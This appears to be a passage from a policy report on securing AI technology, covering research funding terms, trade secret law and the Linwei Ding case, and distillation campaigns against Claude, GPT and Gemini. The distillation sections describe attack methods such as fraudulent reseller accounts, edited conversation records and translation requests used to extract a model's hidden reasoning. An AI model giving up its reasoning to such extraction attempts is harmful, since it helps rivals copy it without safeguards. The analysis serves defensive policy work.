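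The objection is weaker when a project adds much more to safety than to capability. Companies already spend so much on capability that one academic grant will rarely speed it up by more than a few days, while the same grant could fund a large share of all the work on a neglected safety problem. There can be exceptions, because a single published insight can spread to every developer. Funders will have to use judgment in hard cases, but they can ask applicants who would use their results and for what, and fund the riskier projects only if the researchers agree to review the results before releasing them.

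### Strings attached to the money

Funders can also use their terms to make research more open, as the AI Cyber Challenge did with its licence condition. The *2025 AI Action Plan* would require federally funded researchers to disclose the datasets that AI models use in their research, unless the data are proprietary or sensitive. It would also give researchers who had released good datasets an advantage when they applied for new grants. Since 2022, US policy has directed agencies to make the papers they fund free to read on publication.

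Other terms keep more of the results private. In the consortium Kraprayoon proposes, companies would keep full commercial rights to what they develop, while the government could use it for its own purposes. Companies would be more willing to join on those terms, but a developer outside the consortium might have to pay for a defence that taxpayers helped fund. Kraprayoon also suggests a patent pool, which lets companies license many patents through a single agreement.

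Security conditions on government funding tend to reduce research, mostly by limiting who can take part. NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum from January 2021, requires researchers who apply for US federal money to disclose their foreign funding and appointments. It also requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money to run a security programme that covers cybersecurity, foreign travel and staff training. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars people in "malign" foreign talent programmes from federally funded projects. These programmes, typically run by countries such as China, pay researchers abroad and may require them to hand over knowledge or hide the relationship.

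Such rules can expose a researcher with an undisclosed second employer. They do little to stop foreign governments from reading the results, since most of the work is published in public journals. They also take up universities' time and may discourage honest collaboration. Disclosure is therefore easier to justify than a ban based on nationality. IFP notes that agencies could limit prizes to US people and organisations, which would keep the money in the US but could exclude useful partners. For example, the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge included researchers from two South Korean universities and Samsung.

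Conditions on grants have little influence on frontier developers, which can do without the money. IFP therefore suggests attaching security requirements to something they need more. The government would set up zones where companies building very large data centres would get faster permits and help with energy supplies. In return, companies would have to meet existing federal security standards, including the strictest level of the Pentagon's CMMC scheme. IFP acknowledges that those standards are incomplete for AI data centres, so the government would also help companies directly. A developer that already had enough land and power could still decline the offer.

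## How does intellectual property law protect AI systems from theft?

Even a developer that turns down public money and the conditions attached to it needs the courts if somebody steals its technology. It can rely on trade secret law, copyright, patents and contracts. These cover different parts of an AI system, and each leaves a gap.

| Right | What it covers in an AI system | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
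| Trade secret | Weights, code, training methods and chip designs, while they stay secret | Rivals may use whatever they discover independently |
| Copyright | Code and documents, but doubtfully weights | Anyone may use the underlying ideas |
| Patent | New technical methods and hardware | The inventor must disclose the invention |
| Contract | Whatever the parties agree to | It binds only those who sign |

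Copyright protects the particular way someone wrote a program. A thief who copies a developer's training code infringes the copyright, but a rival who learns the method and writes new code does not. It is less clear whether copyright protects weights, because US copyright requires a human author and an automatic training process sets the weights. A developer could argue that its staff chose the data and settings, so the weights are their work just as a compiled program is the programmer's work. But a programmer decides what each part of a program does, while nobody chooses the individual weights.

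A patent lasts up to 20 years from the application and applies even to a rival who later has the same idea independently. In return, the inventor must explain the invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it. The patent office normally publishes the application after 18 months, unless the government orders it kept secret. Patents therefore suit training methods poorly, because any competitor can read the patent and use the method inside its own data centre, where the owner can rarely detect it. US courts also reject patents on abstract ideas. In 2025 an appeals court held in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough to qualify for a patent.

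Contracts fill some of these gaps. Google's employees promise to keep confidential information "in strict confidence" and to take no copies when they leave, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against the engineer Linwei Ding. These promises don't bind someone who buys a stolen file from an employee. Terms of service also bind a developer's customers, which matters when a rival uses a model's outputs to copy it.

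### What counts as a trade secret

Trade secret law covers the most, including weights and algorithmic insights. Two US statutes share one definition. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes theft a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court. An owner or prosecutor has to show that:

- the information is not generally known, and others could not readily find it out by proper means
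- it has economic value because it is secret
- the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

The weights of a closed model easily meet the first two conditions, since customers see only the model's answers and a competitor who obtained the weights would save the cost of training. Published weights fail the first condition. An insight can qualify even if two companies discovered it separately, as long as both keep it secret. A record of failed experiments can qualify too, because it would save a rival from repeating them.

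The defendant must also have obtained, disclosed or used the secret improperly, for example through theft, bribery or a breach of confidence. Independent discovery and reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it) are lawful. The law therefore does not protect a developer when someone else independently discovers the same algorithmic insight, which is the most common way to lose one.

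Ding's trial shows how much care a jury expects under the third condition. The indictment lists guards, cameras, badge-controlled doors, two-factor login, logs of file transfers, staff training and limits on network access from countries such as China. It also alleges that only staff who needed the secrets for their work could reach them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports the defence's reply that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents. Some documents had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already public in patents. The jury still convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets in all seven categories that prosecutors charged.

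Measures that count as "reasonable" can therefore fall well short of what a developer needs against a serious attacker. Many of Google's measures are typical of SL1 or SL2. Suppose 160,000 employees can open a document, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of stealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999999^160,000, or about 15%. If only 1,000 could open it, the chance would be 0.1%. A company that restricts access only enough to satisfy a jury misses most of this reduction in risk.

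### How Linwei Ding took Google's secrets

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI supercomputers. On 21 May 2022 he began uploading internal material to a personal account. By the following spring he had moved 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors identified 105 of them as trade secrets, covering Google's own AI chips, the systems it builds around other companies' chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card. They did not accuse Ding of taking any model's weights.

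Within a month of the first upload, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He later left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. According to The Wire China, he told investors in Beijing in November 2023 that fewer than ten people in the world could build computing systems of this size and that he was one of them.

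In early December 2023, Google's security team noticed 66 newly uploaded files. An investigator questioned Ding by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted all confidential material, and closed the case. Three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google about the Beijing presentation. Google then searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads more than 19 months after they began. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

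### Why Google missed it

Ding copied text and screenshots into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed the authors' names and folder locations that the monitoring software used to recognise sensitive files.

The volume of data made the search harder. The Wire China reports that Google's software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, or about two billion over the roughly 11 months of Ding's main uploads. If each document he uploaded counted as one event, his uploads were roughly one in every 1.7 million events. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.01% of events would raise 600 false alarms a day.

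But Google also missed simpler signs. While Ding was in China in December 2023, an intern scanned Ding's badge at the office to make him appear present. The indictment describes an automatic alert for mismatches between badge and login locations, yet Google failed to flag this one. The December investigator could also have checked Ding's older uploads, which Google had already logged. The clearest lesson is that when an employee moves confidential files, the company should make an inexpensive check of that person's history before accepting an explanation.

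### From fourteen convictions to seven

The Economic Espionage Act contains two offences. Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) requires the thief to intend to benefit someone other than the owner, and to intend or know that the theft will harm the owner. It carries up to 10 years in prison per count. Economic espionage (section 1831) requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, and carries up to 15 years. Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft in March 2024, then expanded the charges to seven counts of each offence.

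Ding argued before the trial that no government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that section 1831 does not require sponsorship, as Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors therefore had to prove only what Ding intended or knew.

At the trial in January 2026, the defence argued that the files were personal notes and that prosecutors had no evidence Ding had sent them to anyone. Government witnesses testified that the documents would let a competitor skip much of a design process that took Google more than ten years, while a defence expert found it implausible that anyone could rebuild the system from them. The jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

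Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The problem was that prosecutors had identified the theft as uploads that ended in April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came mostly from that autumn. Ding had also downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when his plans were clearer, but Chhabria said that prosecutors had not presented this to the jury as the theft. In an earlier order, he wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)).

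On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the acquittals, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

### Does the sentence deter anyone?

Other thieves have received much longer sentences. An engineer who stole missile-detection technology got 46 months (the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*). Walter Liew, who sold DuPont's method for making a white pigment to Chinese state-owned companies, got 15 years. The comparison is imperfect because Liew had contracts worth roughly $28 million, while Ding's theft was, in Chhabria's view, "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After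 IP Theft Trial*).

The restitution is only slightly more than a year of the salary Rongshu offered. Ding may also lose his US residence permit, and he will struggle to find a job like his old one. An engineer who wants to stay in Silicon Valley may fear those losses more than the prison term.

A potential thief also considers the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 20%, a one-year sentence amounts to an expected 2.4 months in prison. Tripling either the chance or the sentence raises this to 7.2 months, but criminologists generally find that raising the chance deters more. Ding's case is worrying because Google found the main theft only through an outside tip. If Google had found it two days later, he might have been in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

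### When staff join a competitor

Companies can sue without waiting for a prosecutor, and they need only show that their account is more likely true than not. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain source code and knowledge about running data centres. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because, although xAI had described what former employees allegedly took, it had not adequately alleged that OpenAI itself encouraged the thefts or used the material. She allowed xAI to amend the complaint. A company can search its own logs for evidence of theft, but it has no right to search a competitor's logs before a lawsuit is under way.

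A non-compete clause would avoid the problem by temporarily barring employees from joining a rival. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, has refused to enforce such clauses since 1872. Its courts also won't stop someone from taking a job merely because they would inevitably use what they know. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court blocked the rule and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

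The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake Boston's technology industry, because engineers took their know-how from company to company. Michigan provides better evidence because it began enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that the rate at which inventors there changed employers then fell by about 8% relative to states that still refused enforcement. The drop was larger among specialists. Frontier AI researchers are highly specialised, so enforcing non-competes would probably slow the spread of insights between developers, including safety methods that every developer should have.

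### Reaching culprits abroad

Prosecution works badly against foreign companies. The United States charged the Chinese state-owned Pangang Group in 2012 with buying the DuPont secrets from Liew. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) describes years of argument over how to deliver a summons and whether the companies had immunity as part of a foreign state. The government won on immunity, went to trial in July 2026 and dropped the case a week later without explanation.

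The US government can sanction foreigners for trade-secret theft without a trial. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2022) requires the president to report at least once a year on foreigners who knowingly took part in or benefited from significant trade-secret theft that threatens US security or the economy. The president must impose at least five of twelve listed penalties on a company, unless he waives them in the national interest.

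The government first used the Act in February 2026, three years after it became law, according to King & Spalding's *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). It sanctioned a Russian dealer in hacking tools, the dealer's owner and an affiliated company. An employee of a US defence contractor had stolen eight such tools, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026).

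In October 2026, the US government sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, a start-up investor that had bought a stake in Zhisuan, along with three related entities. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a US Treasury notice, lists penalties for MiraclePlus's funds that include freezing property under US jurisdiction and barring Americans from making significant investments in the funds. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

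Zhisuan had only two full-time employees and one part-timer at the end of 2023, so sanctioning it alone would achieve little. MiraclePlus backs many start-ups and has more to lose, so sanctioning it gives other investors a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from. But the government has punished an investor even though prosecutors never showed that Ding passed the files to anyone.

The US International Trade Commission can also ban imports of goods that a foreign company made with stolen trade secrets, even if the theft took place abroad. It handles dozens of cases a year, most of them about patents. An import ban could stop a shipment of AI chips, but an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the Commission's power covers physical articles and not digital transmissions. A foreign company could therefore still offer US customers a model over the internet, even if it built the model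 with stolen secrets.

Trade restrictions can do more damage. In October 2018, the Commerce Department restricted American sales to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker, and days later prosecutors accused the company of using secrets stolen from the American company Micron. Without American equipment, Jinhua largely stopped production. A US judge acquitted it in 2024. The restriction worked quickly because it required no proof of guilt, which is also the main objection to using it as a punishment. Broader measures, such as US tariffs imposed on Chinese goods since 2018 partly over intellectual property, also affect companies that nobody has accused of theft.

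### The China Initiative and its cost to science

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prioritize cases of economic espionage and other threats from China. *MIT Technology Review* compiled a database in 2021 and found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, but that share is hard to interpret because some cases were still open and many defendants were abroad.

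Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 concerned "research integrity", typically a scientist's failure to disclose Chinese funding or appointments. Several of those prosecutions failed. A judge acquitted the engineer Anming Hu in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. Prosecutors won others, including one against the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber for lying about his Chinese ties.

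Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 US-based scientists of Chinese descent in the winter of 2021–22. Of these, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and many who think about leaving will stay. But publication records also suggest that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by about 75% after the China Initiative began, although the pandemic and better opportunities in China must explain part of the increase.

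Even a small increase in departures could be damaging in AI, because researchers who leave can legally take years of know-how with them. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading 2022 AI conference and found that 38% of the top researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States.

Defenders of the Initiative reply that the threat was real. The Justice Department said about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions involved conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. In one of its strongest cases, a jury convicted the Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun in 2021 of trying to steal aircraft-engine technology, and he was sentenced to 20 years in prison. Matthew Olsen, who ended the Initiative in February 2022, said genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutors. He ended it because grouping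 the cases under one country's name had created a perception of bias.

This defence is much more convincing for theft than for paperwork offences. The government can prosecute theft without a programme named after a country, and it charged Ding two years after the Initiative ended. Suspicion of bias has persisted, however. At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if a different country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

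## Can governments stop rivals from copying a model through its outputs?

Linwei Ding had to work at Google to take its files, but a rival can distil a model without an insider by buying access to its answers. Distillation is hard to police because AI developers, including the victims, also use it for ordinary purposes.

### How distillation works

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To distil a stronger model, a developer writes a large set of prompts, collects the stronger model's answers and trains its own model to predict them. For an answer made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training minimises the sum of −log p(yₜ), where p(yₜ) is the probability that the weaker model gave to token t after reading the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum is zero only if the weaker model was certain to write the same answer.

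The stronger model can also generate practice tasks, or grade the weaker model's attempts so that training can reward the good ones. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially valuable because the weaker model learns the method as well as the result.

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how well this can work by training several small open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its large model R1. One of the small models solved 73% of the problems from a mathematics competition, compared with only 47% when DeepSeek trained the same starting model by trial and error instead.

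A copying campaign is unauthorised because of how the rival developer gets the model's answers and the terms it accepted. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The leading American developers also forbid customers, in their terms of service, to use answers to build competing models. Chinese companies get around the location rules through resellers, which run large networks of accounts under false identities.

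### What the copy gains and lacks

According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the benefits of distillation are uneven. A company with no training process for a skill can improve enormously by collecting a leading model's answers in that area. But most distillation just uses a model to clean up and refine existing data, which many models can do.

Anthropic has measured how much a copier gains from seeing Claude's full reasoning rather than summaries of it. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, a model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the copier's score by 8.6 percentage points. This comparison doesn't measure how much the copier gained from Claude altogether,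 which would require the score of the same model without any of Claude's answers.

A copy usually lacks the original's safeguards. A developer copying a model's coding skills collects its answers to coding questions and has no reason to collect refusals, so the new model learns to code without learning when to decline. The developer could add its own safeguards, but Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says companies have released such models without safeguards to match their abilities.

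### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies on political topics | Request data led to specific researchers |
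| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each (16 million exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts). If the campaigns lasted three months, that would be about seven a day, fewer than many programmers send. A cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have affected the average account, and a cap of 335 would only have made the companies open twice as many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of other customers.

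A request for careful data analysis looks innocent unless tens of thousands of similar ones come from coordinated accounts. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and thousands of variations on one prompt. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

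Anthropic attributed a later and much larger campaign to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is up to about 860 exchanges per account per day. A daily cap would do more to limit such traffic, but it would also restrict genuine customers whose coding agents send hundreds of requests a day.

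### What OpenAI and the US agencies allege

In February 2026, OpenAI made a similar complaint to US lawmakers about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, Computer Weekly reported. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) notes that OpenAI also mentioned Chinese university laboratories. Google reported a single campaign that sent over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model.

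In September 2026 the US government backed the accusations in an advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

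Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and neither of those models was on sale before August of that year. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which Moonshot would not have needed false accounts to distil.

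These flaws do not undermine the central claim that large campaigns took place. Several American companies have reported the same behaviour, and their descriptions of resellers and replaced accounts agree. However, these companies compete with those they accuse, and the request data behind their attributions is not public.

China's foreign ministry called the advisory "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). It accused the United States of double standards and threatened "resolute countermeasures" against any action. The commerce ministry's argument is a fair defence of distillation as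 a method, but it does not address the false accounts.

### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The volume of data gives only a rough idea of how much the copying helped. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude each produced 2,000 tokens, it obtained 300 million tokens. It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 50,000 times as many. On the same assumption, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 26 billion tokens, which is still small compared with a full training run.

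But a small amount of the right data can help a lot at the end of training, when a model already trained on much of the internet learns to reason or use tools. DeepSeek's small models improved greatly with 800,000 examples. Even 150,000 exchanges could therefore help with a narrow skill, although they could not supply the general knowledge and engineering behind a frontier model.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written in spring 2026 by a supporter of sanctions, concedes that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese company. On this question, the September advisory relies mainly on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those show that the companies value the data, but a company may work hard to get data that saves it six months even if it could manage without it.

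American developers' new defences may provide better evidence of how much the Chinese companies rely on distillation. If it is the core of their strategy, their progress should slow noticeably once they can get fewer answers from American models, unless they find equally good ones elsewhere.

### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it, he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract the abilities of American models, ASIS International reported. He acknowledged that the resulting models do not fully replicate the originals, but said they perform comparably on selected benchmarks at lower cost.

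According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the government committed to telling American companies about attackers and their tactics, helping the companies coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The September advisory partly fulfils the first and third of these commitments.

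The US government has so far tried to hold companies accountable only through public accusations and diplomacy. In April, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments and sent a formal message to Beijing. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology.

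### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress has considered a more formal process. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) in the House on 15 April. It covers "model extraction attacks" on closed models with American owners. As introduced, it would work as follows:

- Within 180 days, the State Department and other agencies would determine which foreign entities had carried out attacks or sold fraudulent access.
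- Within 210 days, the Commerce Department would report the findings to Congress and publish advice on defending models.
- The State Department would keep a public list of the attackers.
- A committee of agencies would vote on adding attackers to the Entity List.
- The president could freeze attackers' property under US jurisdiction, but would not have to.

The vote on the Entity List would apply only to attacks after the first assessment. The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 would not trigger it, but the president could still freeze the property of the companies behind them.

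The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. In June, Huizenga filed its text as an amendment to a larger bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it.

### Would sanctions change anything?

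Distillation is cheap compared with what it can save. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a good American model in 2025, the 26 billion tokens in the MiniMax example would cost about $390,000, plus the prompts. That is less than many AI researchers earn in a year. To deter distillation, a penalty has to threaten something much more valuable, such as access to foreign customers, investors or computing power.

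*From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that the president's discretion is an advantage, because he can offer to withhold sanctions if a company stops copying models. But he could also give up the threat of sanctions in a trade deal unrelated to AI. The public list would at least show Congress which companies he had chosen not to punish.

The Commerce Department put Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 over its alleged help to China's military. Even so, the September advisory accuses the company of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. A listing restricts what American companies may supply, but a company that already buys access under false names can continue to do so. Full financial sanctions would be harsher, especially for Alibaba, which has shares on the New York Stock Exchange and a large business abroad. They would also hurt Alibaba's American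 customers and investors, and China might retaliate.

### A weak claim in court

Existing law does not fit distillation well, although American officials and companies often call it theft of intellectual property. A model's answers, like its weights, usually lack the human author that US copyright requires. Even if copyright applied, OpenAI and Anthropic assign whatever rights they have in the answers to the customer.

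Trade secret law is little help either, because a company that sells answers to millions of people does not keep them secret, and rivals may lawfully reverse-engineer a product. A developer has a stronger case if a rival obtains its model's hidden reasoning or uses deception to collect answers. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes could amount to taking a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote. But that bot copied much of a secret database, whereas collecting millions of a model's answers does not reveal its weights.

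Breach of contract is easier to prove, but the contract may be with a reseller that gave a false name, and Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments. American courts don't always enforce terms of service either. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that copyright law overrode an attempt by the social network X to stop a company from copying users' public posts, partly because X did not own the posts. A distiller could make the same argument against an AI company that tries to control the answers its model gives customers.

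The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, applies more naturally to someone who opens new accounts after a ban than to a customer who misuses a model's answers. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) expects that neither this law nor the trade secret statute would stop industrial-scale campaigns linked to states.

The theft bill avoids most of these problems because it does not create a new property right or require a court to find infringement of an existing one. Officials would decide who had carried out an attack, and could infer a company's purpose from the volume and timing of its requests. This is faster, but an innocent company would have less opportunity to challenge the evidence before it was publicly listed.

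### Better defences, and the antitrust obstacle

In October 2026, Anthropic reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data that distillers collect from Claude by 90 to 99%. New customers can no longer edit the record of a conversation, which distillers had done to make Claude reveal its reasoning. A detection system blocks other attempts to extract the reasoning, such as requests to translate it, and wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. Anthropic also charges for blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts expensive.

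This looks more effective than anything the government has done, but large campaigns would still yield a lot of data after such a reduction. If the figures applied to exchanges, a 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as the three February campaigns combined. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, ten times the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

The defences are also costly, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning them away. Distillers can still buy good answers from a competitor with weaker defences. Governments can help most with this problem, by getting companies to act together.

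Antitrust law makes it harder for AI companies to share information about distillation, because it restricts agreements between competitors. A court would usually weigh the benefits of sharing information against any harm to competition. Sharing the internet addresses of fraudulent accounts would probably pass this test. Sharing customers' spending, or jointly agreeing to refuse a reseller, would be riskier. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, were sharing little about distillation because they did not know what the law allowed. The September advisory urged them to share more.

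The government has removed this kind of uncertainty before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to sharing legitimate cybersecurity information. The following year, Congress included an antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. But that law excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service, so it is poorly suited to distillers who open ordinary accounts and break the rules. A similar statement from the two agencies on distillation would take almost no resources. Companies could also report attackers to a government office that combines the reports and sends out warnings, so competitors would not have to deal with each other directly.

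The advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could spoil their training data, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why. Blocking the request is fairer because the customer can then complain.

### Do AI companies have any right to complain?

The companies that accuse rivals of copying their models trained those models on other people's work. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that news organisations, artists and others are suing American AI companies for using that work without permission or payment. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* mocks these companies for complaining about data theft.

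The companies' legal defence of training on copyrighted work makes it harder for them to object when rivals train on their models' outputs. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training Claude on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, and compared it to a person learning to write by reading. DeepSeek could argue that the same reasoning applies to training its model on Claude's outputs.

The same case also supports the companies' reply that how a developer obtains its material matters. The judge held that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. Distillers used false identities to obtain their material and continued after repeated bans. A distilled model also competes directly with the original, which counts against fair use. On this view, Anthropic's use of pirated books and MiniMax's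 use of fraudulent accounts were both wrong.

The safety argument for stopping copying holds regardless of the companies' own conduct. If a distilled model helps someone make a biological weapon, the harm is the same even if the American model it learned from was trained on unlicensed novels. But this argument supports rules about safeguards more than rules about copying. A distilled model with good safeguards would add little danger, and a model that a company built from scratch and released without safeguards could be as harmful as a distilled model without them.

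### Researchers and open-model builders

Academics distil models because distillation is one of the few ways to produce a capable model on a small budget. In 2023 Stanford researchers built a model called Alpaca from 52,000 answers by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. They released it for non-commercial use only, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' answers to build competing models.

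The theft bill exempts training that complies with a model owner's terms, so each company could decide which research counts as an attack. As introduced, the bill applies to attacks by foreign persons from any country, but not to attacks by American companies. Read literally, it could cover a Swiss doctoral student who repeated the Alpaca experiment in breach of an American company's terms. Officials would be unlikely to sanction a student, but a university's lawyers might still advise against the project.

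The Center for Data Innovation says the definition is too broad because it relies so heavily on terms of service. Congress could narrow it to cases that involve a false identity or the evasion of a block, which would still cover the campaigns Anthropic described. Johnson reports that another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the standards institute NIST define distillation attacks separately from ordinary sharing between open models. Its standards would be voluntary.

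People who distil open-weight models usually have a licence to do so, but they could still lose customers. The Senate's proposed defence bill for 2027 would bar the Pentagon from using models by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese companies, along with any model "substantially derived" from them, including by distillation. An American start-up that trained its model partly on answers from Alibaba's Qwen might have to prove how much of the model's ability came from those answers, which even its engineers may not know. Financial sanctions would create similar uncertainty for companies that have built products on Chinese models. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* recommends general licences and transition periods for these companies.

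## When does intellectual property law get in the way of safety research?

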